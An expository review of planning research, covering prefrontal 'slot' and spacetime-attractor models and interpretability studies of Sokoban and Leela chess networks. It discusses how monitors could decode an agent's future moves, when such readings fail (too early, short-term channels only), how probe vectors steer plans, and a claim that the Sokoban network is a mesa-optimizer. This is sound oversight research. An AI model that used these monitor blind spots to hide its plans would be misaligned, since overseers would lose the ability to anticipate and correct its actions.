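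In hierarchical accounts, the brain handles different timescales separately. In 2009, Matthew Botvinick, Yael Niv and Andrew Barto suggested that the prefrontal cortex stores which option, or multi-step course of action, is running. Iva Brunec and Ida Momennejad later argued from brain scans of people navigating virtual routes that areas nearer the front of the prefrontal cortex have longer horizons. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* suggests that the prefrontal cortex should contain representations of space, action and reward at several scales.

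These accounts differ on what should happen after one action. With gates, probably only the store for the next move would change. With slots numbered from the present, every remaining step would move one slot closer to the present. An option's label would stay the same until the option's termination condition was met. The accounts are compatible, since an animal could use slots for the next few steps and a longer-lasting label for the subgoal those steps serve.

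### The spacetime attractor

Monkeys that watch a sequence on a screen only need to store it in their slots, but an animal that plans has to work out what to store. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network that works this out, called the spacetime attractor.

An attractor network has connections that push its activity towards certain stable patterns. The brain's sense of direction is thought to work this way. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and it excites neurons with similar preferences and inhibits those with different ones. Even if the visual input is noisy, the activity settles into a single bump that marks one direction.

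In the spacetime attractor, each neuron has a preferred place and a preferred delay, $\delta$. A neuron with $\delta = 0$ fires when the agent is at the neuron's preferred place, and a neuron with $\delta = 3$ fires when the agent expects to be there after three actions. Neurons with the same delay form one slot. They compete with each other because the agent can only be in one place at a time.

For each pair of neighbouring delays, the connections between slots copy the map of the environment. A neuron for one place at delay 2 excites a neuron for another place at delay 3 only if the agent can get from the first place to the second in one action.

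Two inputs then select a path. The agent's current location goes to the slot for $\delta = 0$, and each later slot receives the rewards that will be available at that time. The activity settles when every neuron satisfies

$$r_\delta(i) \propto F_\delta(i) \times B_\delta(i) \times e^{\beta R_\delta(i)}$$

where $r_\delta(i)$ is the firing rate of the neuron for place $i$ at delay $\delta$, $R_\delta(i)$ is the reward there at that time, and $\beta$ sets how much rewards matter. $F_\delta(i)$ adds up the firing rates, in the previous slot, of all the places from which the agent could reach $i$ in one action. $B_\delta(i)$ adds up the rates, in the next slot, of all the places that it could reach from $i$. Because the factors multiply, a place without support from both sides gets almost no activity, however large its reward.

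Jensen and colleagues give the example of someone with a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema booking in four. The $\delta = 2$ slot receives a reward input at the restaurant, and the $\delta = 4$ slot receives one at the cinema. To see how the network fills in the rest, suppose that home, a square, the restaurant, a bridge and the cinema lie in that order along one street, each an hour's walk from the next.

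No reward input specifies where the agent should be in one hour or in three. At $\delta = 3$, the neuron for the bridge gets support from both the restaurant and the cinema, since the bridge is next to both. The neuron for the square gets support only from the restaurant, so it falls silent. The same process selects the square at $\delta = 1$. The network settles on home, square, restaurant, bridge, cinema, and the agent reads its next move, a walk to the square, from the $\delta = 1$ slot.

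An hour later the agent is at the square. The restaurant has moved to the $\delta = 1$ slot, the bridge to $\delta = 2$ and the cinema to $\delta = 3$. Jensen and colleagues compare this to a conveyor belt, and note that El-Gaby and colleagues saw similar dynamics in mice. In the hand-built model, the shift happens mainly because the inputs change to reflect the agent's new location and the booking that is now one hour away. For a short time after each action, additional connections copy each slot's contents into the slot before it. These connections make the shift steadier, but the main results don't depend on them.

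The conveyor belt lets the agent follow a path without replanning it at every step. It would also help an observer, because a probe for the $\delta = 3$ slot would always read the action planned for three steps ahead. If the slots instead stood for the first, second and third steps of the original plan, the observer would need to know how many steps the agent had already taken.

The timing of the reading also matters. At first the activity is spread over many places. If two equally good routes lead to the goal, both appear in the slots and compete until one wins, and the winner can vary from trial to trial. A monitor that read the slots too early would see a mixture of two plans, only one of which the agent would follow.

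### Rewards that move

Jensen and colleagues compared the spacetime attractor with two standard models that store values instead of paths. They used mazes with 16 locations and four tasks with progressively less stable rewards. In the first task, the goal stayed in one place throughout. In the second, it moved between trials, and in the third, it moved during a trial, so the agent had to intercept it. In the last task, which they called the reward landscape, every location had a new random reward between −1 and +1 at every time step. To follow the best path, the agent might have to pass up a reward now to collect a larger one later.

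Temporal difference learning stores one value for each location and adjusts it after each move:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha \left( r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \right)$$

If a move leads to more reward than the old value predicted, the value goes up by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference. Over many trials, value spreads backwards from the goal. The stored values become wrong when the goal moves, so this method solved the task only when the goal never moved.

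The successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place $s'$ if it starts from $s$, with later visits counting for less. It multiplies these numbers by the current rewards:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s') \, r(s')$$

When the goal moves between trials, only $r$ changes and the agent can compute new values immediately, which is why it solved the first two tasks. But $M$ adds up visits without recording when they happen. If the goal will be at a café for three steps and then at a park for three, the successor representation gives each place its average reward over the whole trial, so the agent may arrive at the café just after the goal has left.

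The spacetime attractor solved all four tasks, because each slot receives the rewards for its own moment. This shows that the order and timing of future events have to be represented somehow. It doesn't show that an agent must store a path. For comparison, Jensen and colleagues also built an agent that computes a separate value for each place at each time:

$$V(t, s) = R_{ts} + \max_{s'} V(t+1, s')$$

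where $s'$ ranges over the places it can reach next. This agent also behaves optimally, yet it only stores how good each place would be at each moment, and it picks the best neighbour as it goes. Its behaviour alone could not distinguish it from an agent with a stored path.

### What trained networks learned

An artificial network trained only to choose good moves could learn either solution. To find out which, Jensen and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 800 units on the reward landscape. The training signal concerned only the next action and did not require the networks to represent anything further ahead. It also penalised strong activity and large weights, to favour efficient solutions. The networks saw the rewards during an initial planning period and then had to act for six steps without seeing them again.

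Linear probes could decode the network's future locations from its activity, both before it started to move and while it was moving. The main concern was that a probe might decode the current location and the values around it, then compute the path from them. Jensen and colleagues therefore tested each probe only on trials where the agent's current location was absent from the probe's training data. They also trained one probe to decode the location at step 3 from the activity at step 1. The same probe could decode the location two steps ahead at other times, as expected if the plan moves along a conveyor belt.

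The network's connections also appeared to match the layout of its maze, although nobody had put that layout into the weights. Jensen and colleagues expressed the weights as links between places at different delays. The links between neighbouring delays had a correlation of 0.91 with the map of the network's own maze, compared with 0.72 for the maps of other mazes.

Jensen and colleagues then intervened on the stored path. In a maze with one good route and one slightly worse one, the network settled on the better route, and weak stimulation didn't change that. Strong stimulation of a single location on the worse route, at a single delay, switched the whole representation to that route, including the slots they had not stimulated. This is good evidence that the steps constrain one another rather than being separate forecasts. It is weaker evidence about the actions that would have followed,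 because the experiment measured changes in the stored path.

Networks trained on a static or moving goal did not reliably learn to represent the future explicitly. They solved their own tasks but failed on the reward landscape, whereas networks trained on the landscape could also solve the simpler tasks. Their simpler solutions, however, needed less activity and smaller weights. Whether a network stores a path may therefore depend on whether its training tasks required one. Finding no plan in a network trained on easy tasks gives little reason to expect none in a network trained on hard ones.

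### When the rewards or the walls change

If the cinema moves the film forward by an hour, the reward input goes to a different slot and the network settles on a new path. No connections have to change. If the rewards disappear altogether, the hand-built network loses its plan and its activity spreads out again around the agent's current position. The trained networks, by contrast, had to keep their plans without further reward input, because they saw the rewards only at the start. (Jensen and colleagues also trained a version that saw rewards throughout, and it learned similar representations.)

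The hand-built network could get stuck on a worse plan. When a short and a long route led to the same goal, it normally settled on the short one, but if Jensen and colleagues started it in a state close to the long route, it stayed with the long route. The trained networks seemed less prone to this. After strong stimulation had pushed them onto the worse path, they returned to the better one when the stimulation stopped, while the hand-built network did not. An agent like the hand-built network might therefore keep following an old plan after a small change had made another one better, much as an options agent does when it finishes every option it starts.

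New walls are harder to handle because the network stores its map of the maze in its connections. Jensen and colleagues trained further networks on mazes whose walls changed on every trial, and these did nearly as well as networks trained on one maze. They seemed to represent future moves between places as well as future places. The input for a wall inhibited the moves that would have passed through it, so the network planned with the remaining moves. The patterns shifted between mazes, so someone who had identified the slots in one maze couldn't rely on finding them in exactly the same directions in another.

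All of these slots advance one action at a time. To represent a rough long-term plan alongside a detailed short-term one, Jensen and colleagues suggest stacking several spacetime attractors. A higher network would plan over large regions, and a lower one would treat the next region as its goal and plan the individual steps. If each level had six slots and each higher-level step covered six lower-level steps, two levels could reach 36 steps ahead with 12 slots, where a single level would need 36. The higher plan would shift only once every six actions. This stacked design is the closest these models come to representing plans at several horizons. It resembles a policy that chooses among options, except that the higher level also stores the options to come.

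### Planning as inference

Both Jensen and colleagues and Donnarumma and colleagues build on an idea called planning as inference. The agent assumes that it will succeed and asks which path would make that likely:

$$p(\text{path} \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\text{success} \mid \text{path}) \; p(\text{path})$$

Suppose a cursor must reach a point one cell up and two cells to the left in exactly three moves. Before the goal appears, all 64 sequences of up, down, left and right are equally likely. Only three of them reach the goal: up-left-left, left-up-left and left-left-up. Once the goal appears, each of these has a probability of one third if the grid is open. If a wall blocks the cell to the left of the start, two of the three are impossible and up-left-left is certain.

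Donnarumma and colleagues simulated a maze like this with a two-level model. The upper level has a group of neurons for each possible movement at each of three steps, and neurons for the places on the way. The lower level turns the plan into concrete movements and sends sensory evidence back up. Neurons pass messages forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until their activity settles on a sequence. This requires all the steps to be active at the same time, because the last step can't influence the first if the first step's activity has already faded.

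In the simulation, blocked moves lost activity immediately, while possible moves competed for a time. The first move settled fastest, although nobody had programmed it to. A monitor reading such a network would therefore be able to predict the next action with confidence sooner than the later ones.

The model also shows how slots can represent uncertainty. In one simulated task, the animal saw one to three targets and had to look at them in reverse order. The first target shown could therefore be the first, second or third action, depending on how many more were coming. The model kept all three possibilities open until the last target appeared. Similarly, in recordings from monkeys, activity for the first target built up quickly on forward trials but not on backward ones.

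Donnarumma and colleagues also reproduced the near-orthogonal rings that Xie and colleagues had found. The match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their model has a separate population of neurons for each step from the outset, and they say they chose the neurons' tuning to neighbouring targets to fit the data. The trained networks of Jensen and colleagues are a stronger test, because the researchers did not require them to separate the steps.

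The two models also differ in how they treat a step that the agent has completed. In the spacetime attractor, each slot represents the step a fixed number of actions from now, so its contents move one slot closer to the present after each action. In Donnarumma and colleagues' model, a slot always represents the same movement, such as the first or second, and it becomes a record of the past once the agent has made that movement. A probe could therefore give the same reading, "first movement: up", both before the agent moves, when it is an intention, and afterwards, when it is a memory.

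### Short sequences and missing interventions

The recordings cover short sequences of two or three steps in the monkeys and loops of four or five rewards in the mice. Most of Jensen and colleagues' results are for six actions in a maze of 16 locations, although they also tested the hand-built network with horizons of 16 and 32. Each further step needs another copy of the map, so a single-level network for 1,000 places and 100 steps would need 100,000 place-and-delay neurons. A software agent's possible situations are also much harder to list than places in a maze.

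The spacetime attractor also receives the correct future rewards as an input. Jensen and colleagues suggest some possible sources for a brain's estimates of these rewards, but otherwise leave open how it would make them. Their simulations assume that the agent's actions don't change the maze or the rewards. They suggest that, within the network, planning to pick up a key could unlock a door at a later step of the plan, but they haven't yet built this. They expect animals in unfamiliar surroundings to fall back on a slower search through one possible path at a time.

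Jensen and colleagues say that existing data can't test their theory directly. Many laboratory tasks may not engage the mechanism, since an animal could solve them with stored values. The recordings above are also mostly correlational.

In *Microstimulation of Frontal Cortex Can Reorder a Remembered Spatial Sequence*, Histed and Miller (2006) passed small electric currents into the supplementary eye field, a frontal area involved in eye movements, while animals remembered two locations. The stimulation changed the order in which the animals looked at the locations but left their memory of the locations intact. This suggests that the brain stores order separately from content to some extent, and that the stored order affects behaviour. The stimulation was too imprecise to change one chosen step of a plan.

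A direct test would use light to activate only the neurons that represent one place at one delay. If the theory is right, stimulating the neurons for a place three actions ahead should make the animal more likely to be there after three actions. El-Gaby and colleagues similarly predict that stimulating such neurons in mice would affect the animal's choice tens of seconds after the stimulation ends. If the animal instead went to the place on its very next move, whichever delay the experimenters had stimulated, the neurons would be signalling that the place was attractive but not when to go there.

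## A Sokoban-playing network with separate short-term and long-term plans

Researchers can change any number inside an artificial network and watch what the agent does next, whereas nobody has yet overwritten a chosen step of a monkey's plan. Researchers have done this in three studies of networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Although the networks learned from rewards alone, they learned to store the route each box will take, and to store moves due within about ten steps separately from later moves.

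### The puzzle and the network

A standard level covers 8 by 8 squares, some of them walls. The agent pushes a box by walking into it, so it must first get to the side opposite where the box should go. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box pushed against the outer wall can never leave that wall.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a target in the entrance to a corridor, a box beside that target, and another box and target at the corridor's far end. If the agent pushes the nearer box straight onto its target, it earns a reward but blocks the corridor and can no longer solve the level. It should first push the box out of the way, but it can't tell this from its immediate surroundings because the other box and target are at the far end of the corridor.

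All three studies used a design called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The main version has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. At each update, the network computes a square's new numbers from those at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Information therefore travels mostly one square at a time, although a shortcut also sends averages and maximum values to the whole board. The design has no built-in world model or search procedure.

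Guez and colleagues suspected that DRC planned anyway, partly because it solved more levels when they made it wait before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and saw the same effect. They gave it six "thinking steps", during which it keeps seeing the same board and its moves have no effect. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points, to about 81%. A delay could help a network for several reasons, so this result alone doesn't show that it used the extra time to plan.

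### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan might consist of directions attached to squares, and defined two such concepts. A square's agent approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto it. Its box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could only fill them in after each episode had ended.

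For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe that read only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer. These probes did far better than comparison probes that read the board itself. Letting the probes also read the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved them, but it improved the comparison probes a lot. The network therefore seems to store the plan for a square at that square. When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

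The researchers then used the probes' weights to steer the agent. In 200 levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

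| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most of these tests, and their results for the agent's path varied greatly between sets of vectors. Some arbitrary disturbances were apparently enough to push the agent off the short path. The box result in layer 3 shows a much clearer difference, at 80.6% against 4.1% for random vectors.

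The corridor levels help to rule out the possibility that an intervention might make the agent take a worse route by damaging the network, since damage would be unlikely to improve the agent's performance. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of 200 such levels. When Bush and colleagues added the vector for stepping into the corridor, or the one for pushing the nearer box aside, it solved levels that it otherwise failed.

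### Channels for the near and the far future

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that much of the plan can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network by hand. In 20 of them, strong activity at a square means the agent will push a box off that square in a particular direction. Another ten do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 "path channels". Of the other 37, eight represent only the next action, eight mainly mark targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 had no meaning they could identify.

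The researchers tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next by setting the channels' stored values to zero and having the network recompute them from a single observation. This removed any information from earlier steps but kept whatever the network can compute in one step. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. Because there are 59 path channels, their larger number might explain the larger drop, so the researchers also reset a random 37 of them. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

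A network can have a readable long-range plan without storing it between moves. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network with no memory between moves, which solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC without thinking steps. A probe predicted the memoryless network's box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy, although the network had to work out its whole plan again at every step. The erasure experiment is therefore better evidence than a readable plan that DRC relies on a stored one.

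The path channels also differ in how far ahead they reach. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well each channel separated squares where a given move would happen from squares where it wouldn't. Short-term channels did this well for moves up to about ten steps away, and long-term channels for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away. An automatic version of the test found 26 to 33 short-term channels and two to five long-term ones in each of five separately trained networks.

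They then edited channels to change the agent's next action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time. Editing the agent channels worked only 53.2% of the time, because these matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. With the 2024 probes, the success rates were 82.5% for box edits and 20.7% for agent edits. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower rates to their reliance on channels that merely correlate with the plan, the problem illustrated by the corridor agent's unused number $a$.

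These experiments do not isolate the effect of the long-term plan, because the erasure removed short-term and long-term memory together and the edits tested only the next action. The best evidence that the network uses its long-term channels comes from levels where two plans need the same square.

### Two boxes that cross the same square

Suppose the agent is about to push box A right off a square and will later push box B down off the same square. A memory with room for only one direction per square could not hold both moves. Bush and colleagues' probe would output only "right", because they defined the concept as the next push.

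The network stores the two moves in different channels. Before the first push, the short-term channel for "right" and the long-term channel for "down" are both active at the square. The short-term channel for "down" stays inactive, even though the long-term channel is already sending it a signal.

What holds it back is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much new content enters a channel. If we leave out the parts that Taufeeque and colleagues found to matter less, a channel's value at a square is roughly

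$$h \approx o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i \cdot j)$$

where $i$ is the proposed new content, $j$ is the gate, $o$ scales the output and $\mu$ is a constant. The long-term "down" channel acts mainly on $o$, while the short-term "right" channel pushes $j$ towards zero. To see the effect, take $\mu = 0$ and set both $i$ and $o$ to 0.9. With the gate almost shut, at $j = 0.05$, the short-term "down" channel has a value of only 0.04. With $j = 0.9$ it has a value of about 0.60.

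The gate opens once the agent has pushed box A. The next observation shows the agent and the box in new positions, which causes the network's input weights to cancel the move just made. The short-term "right" channel becomes inactive at that square, $j$ rises, and "down" enters the short-term channel. Activity in the long-term channel then fades for three of the four directions. The long-term channel for "up" stays active, so its activity does not always mean "more than ten steps away".

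This arrangement is coarser than the prefrontal activation slots, which give each step of a sequence its own place. The network separates short-term from long-term moves but doesn't mark each move's position in the sequence. An observer can recover the order of moves within one box's route by following the path from square to square, but the order in which the agent will deal with the boxes is harder to recover. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't yet explain when it switches.

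### Building a plan from both ends

At the start of a level the path channels contain no plan, so the network has to build one. Bush and colleagues watched the decoded arrows appear over successive passes. Several chains of arrows grew at the same time, some forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, until they met. The network did this even when the researchers had removed the agent from the board, although in some of these cases the plan later faded.

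Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process to the weights. Some weights respond to the picture of the board and activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Others, which they call plan extension kernels, copy activity from one square to the next along the channel's direction. If the "right" channel is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it one square further right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel activates it one square to the left, where the box would have come from. These kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a world model. Other kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, which allows a route to turn, but they are weaker, so the network tends to extend a route in a straight line for as long as it can.

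Walls and the targets where a route should end contribute negative activity that stops the chain. This activity also lets the network undo a bad choice. In one large level, the backward chain from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the straight-line kernels are stronger. It later turned a corner and ran into a wall. The negative activity at the wall spread back along the chain and weakened it at the junction, which let the other branch grow until it met the chain coming from the box.

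When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They ran similar tests on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making that square's activity positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure is lower partly because negative activity in those channels also serves other purposes.

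One of these uses is choosing between routes. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so a direction with a small advantage soon shuts off the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but only one remained within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels aren't part of this mutual suppression, so "down" can stay active in a long-term channel at a square where "right" is currently the strongest short-term direction.

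It's less clear whether the network compares routes by their consequences, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires. They point to cases where the decoded plan first sent a box along a route the agent couldn't complete, or sent two boxes to one target, and then changed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate value attached to each candidate plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value.

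Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile these findings. They suggest that the path activity itself works somewhat like a value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network takes the route with the strongest activity. However, the activity doesn't measure a route's length. When they started the network with two half-built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network normally takes short routes because they connect to the target first.

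So the network evaluates plans, but crudely. It can distinguish a route that works from one that hits a wall, but it compares the lengths of routes only indirectly, by favouring the one it completes first. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this is enough to make it a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal optimisation. The goal they infer differs harmlessly from the training reward, which penalised every step.

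The way routes grow also limits how far ahead the network can plan. On 40-by-40 boards, activity faded as the chains lengthened, and plans could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, the network solved some of these boards without further training.

### When the network changes its plan

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues forced bad plans on the network and then stopped intervening. In one nearly empty level, they used the box probe to dictate the first four steps of a roundabout route, and the agent followed them. When they stopped at the fifth step, the agent dropped the rest of the route and took a simpler one. They report that this happened in most cases but don't give a rate.

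The recovery may be less impressive than it sounds, because the network may have returned partly to a plan it had never lost. The intervention changed the network's activity only at the current square of the box or agent, so information that contradicted the imposed plan remained at other squares. When two routes were equally good, intervening on the first step alone was enough to commit the agent to whichever route the researchers chose, so a forced change seems to last when no better alternative is available.

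Bush and colleagues changed the board instead of the network. In five example levels, they added a wall across a route that the network had already planned, and each time the decoded plan changed to go around it. In another five, they removed a wall to open a shortcut, and the plan changed in only three. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe would fit these results: a new wall produces negative activity that breaks up the old route, whereas removing a wall leaves the old route in place, where it suppresses other routes. Ten hand-made examples can't show how often the plan changes in either case.

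The agent revises its plan mostly early in a level. To allow time for this, it sometimes starts by walking in a small circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 of these cycles. On hard levels, the decoded plan was less accurate when a cycle began than at the same point in other episodes, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs up to 100%) of 51% against 68%. The plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.0 squares per step compared with 1.4. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. An observer with no access to the activations could therefore treat circling as a sign that the plan is unsettled.

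### What a monitor could read

On hard levels, the 2024 box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to a training level takes 30 steps, so a monitor could often decode the routes of all four boxes well before the agent had moved them. It could check those routes against the walls and flag, for example, a push into a corner. With the path channels, it could also estimate whether the push was imminent. In the crossing example, a monitor that read only the short-term channels would miss box B's push until box A had gone.

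The 50-step figure excludes the first five steps of each episode. Taufeeque and colleagues left these out of the probe's training and test data because the plan is still forming then, but a hasty push during these steps can ruin a level. In levels that the network solved only with extra thinking time, its usual mistake was to put the first box on a target about four steps too early. Likewise, in the corridor levels, the decoded plan at first sends the agent straight into the nearer box, and the agent pushes it before the chain from the far end of the corridor has reached the entrance. A monitor would detect the bad plan only a move or so ahead, so it might do better to watch for an incomplete plan and make the agent wait. With five thinking steps, the agent solved even the levels with 14-square corridors in which it otherwise always made this mistake.

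Several features make this network unusually easy to interpret. Its memory has the same layout as the board, apart from shifts of about a square or two, so researchers know where to find information about a given square. The network has only 1.29 million parameters, and its 96 channels are few enough for people to inspect one by one. Researchers also know what to look for, because nearly everything that matters in Sokoban is where the boxes will go.

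Choosing the right concepts to probe for may matter more than the network's size. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed plans. They withheld Bush and colleagues' paper and disabled web access. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of the paper's main findings. They were best at finding representations of future moves, and less good at explaining how the network builds its plans or at changing those plans. They also missed that the network searches from both ends. The score may overstate their ability, because the paper was already public and the underlying models could have seen it in training. But the same models recovered at most 19.2% in simpler set-ups, often because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe for at the start and their later experiments depended on that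 choice. An agent that edits software or browses the web has no board to suggest a short list of concepts.

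## A chess network that finds the winning line and plays another move

In Sokoban, the routes stored in the network usually match the moves the agent later makes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives a counterexample from chess, with 8,648 puzzles in which a network ranks the winning move first partway through its computation and then plays a different one. In these puzzles the network still represents later moves of the winning line, and those representations still affect its output, but not enough to decide the move.

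### Choosing a move in one pass

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess program built around a neural network. Before each move, it normally searches many possible continuations, guided by the network's move probabilities and its estimates of who will win. Researchers switch this search off to study look-ahead inside the network, meaning computation about moves later than the next one. The network then assigns a probability to every legal move after a single pass through its layers. Even without search, the network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

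The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so each square has its own residual stream. The probability of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square), which gave researchers a good guess about where to look for future moves. The network keeps no activations from one turn to the next, so it has to work out any plan again after the opponent replies.

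### The first evidence of look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tests whether future moves influence the network's choice. It counts each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the network's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the network's follow-up. In one of its puzzles, White gives up a knight, which makes sense only because of the third move. White moves the knight to g6, Black can only reply by taking it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

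The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. For the patching test, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's output but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any unrelated square averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

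The second test was on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Removing that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues also found heads that follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. When they stopped these heads from carrying information out of the third move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. This suggests that the network takes some account of what the third move would achieve.

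Finally, a probe trained to find the third move's target square, given the first move's, was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

All three tests followed a single line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) covers later moves and alternative lines. The fifth move had a clear effect in many types of puzzle. The seventh had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network. These counts include both players' moves, so the seventh move is the network's fourth turn. The same layer-12 head carried information back from the fifth move and, in some puzzles, from the seventh. The effect of a future move tended to be strongest when the opponent had just captured on the square that the network's piece had moved to. How far ahead the network looks therefore depends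 partly on the position.

To look for rival lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network had no clear preference between two first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. This suggests that the network represents both lines in the same pass. The evidence is limited because these puzzles are a tiny, unusual selection from about four million. Cruz also says that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

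### Reading the network's choice before it has finished

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela failed. Sandmann and colleagues studied some of those failures by adapting a method called the logit lens. They take the activations after a chosen layer, cancel what all later layers would add, and pass the result to the part of the network that computes move probabilities. This gives the move that the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

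The intermediate choices are meaningful, because the shortened networks play better chess the later they stop. In a tournament between them, the network that stopped after layer 9 was rated 1055, and the one that stopped after layer 13, the second-to-last (layers are numbered from 0), was rated 1670. The complete network was rated 2268.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right move ranks first after some earlier layer but not in the network's final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if, once the earlier moves had been played, the network gave more than 50% probability to each of its own later moves in the winning line. The network would therefore play the rest of the line if someone else made the first move for it.

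In 87.3% of the puzzles where the network finds the winning line but plays another move, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

### A forgotten checkmate in two

In one of these positions, Black has a queen on a1 and rooks on a2 and a8. The queen can capture on b1 with check, and White's king takes the queen. The rook on a2 then moves to a1, which the queen has just left, and gives checkmate. The king can't take this rook because the one on a8 protects it. The network instead advances a pawn to b5:

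| After layer | Queen takes on b1 | Pawn to b5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.9% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27.7% | 26.6% |
| 12 | 41.8% | 33.6% |
| 13 | 57.0% | 8.9% |
| 14 (final output) | 36.0% | 36.1% |

The final margin between the two moves is tiny, but they lead to very different positions. The network also estimates each player's chance of winning. When Sandmann and colleagues gave it the position after each move, it estimated Black's chance at 99.3% after the capture and 0.2% after the pawn move.

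Other reversals are much larger. In another mate-in-two position, the right move is a queen sacrifice on f1. Its probability is 88.3% after layer 12, 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the output, where the most probable move is a queen retreat to c8.

The network estimated those winning chances in separate passes, with the later positions as input, so they don't show that it compared the moves, or recognized the right one, in the pass in which it chose. On average, its estimated chance of winning a forgotten puzzle was only 21.6% when the input was the starting position, and 75.6% when the input was the position after the right move.

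Another reason for caution is that a winning move can rank first in the early layers without any look-ahead. In the first row of the table, the capture already has a probability of 62.9% after layer 0, probably because early layers favour captures in general.

### Is look-ahead still working in these puzzles?

To find out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on the forgotten puzzles. The network gives the right move some probability even when it plays another, so they could still measure whether an intervention lowered that probability.

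Patching again had an unusually large effect at the third move's target square in the middle and later layers. Removing the single attention link again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the position with the sacrifice on f1, this reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even the small probability the network gave that move depended partly on look-ahead. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

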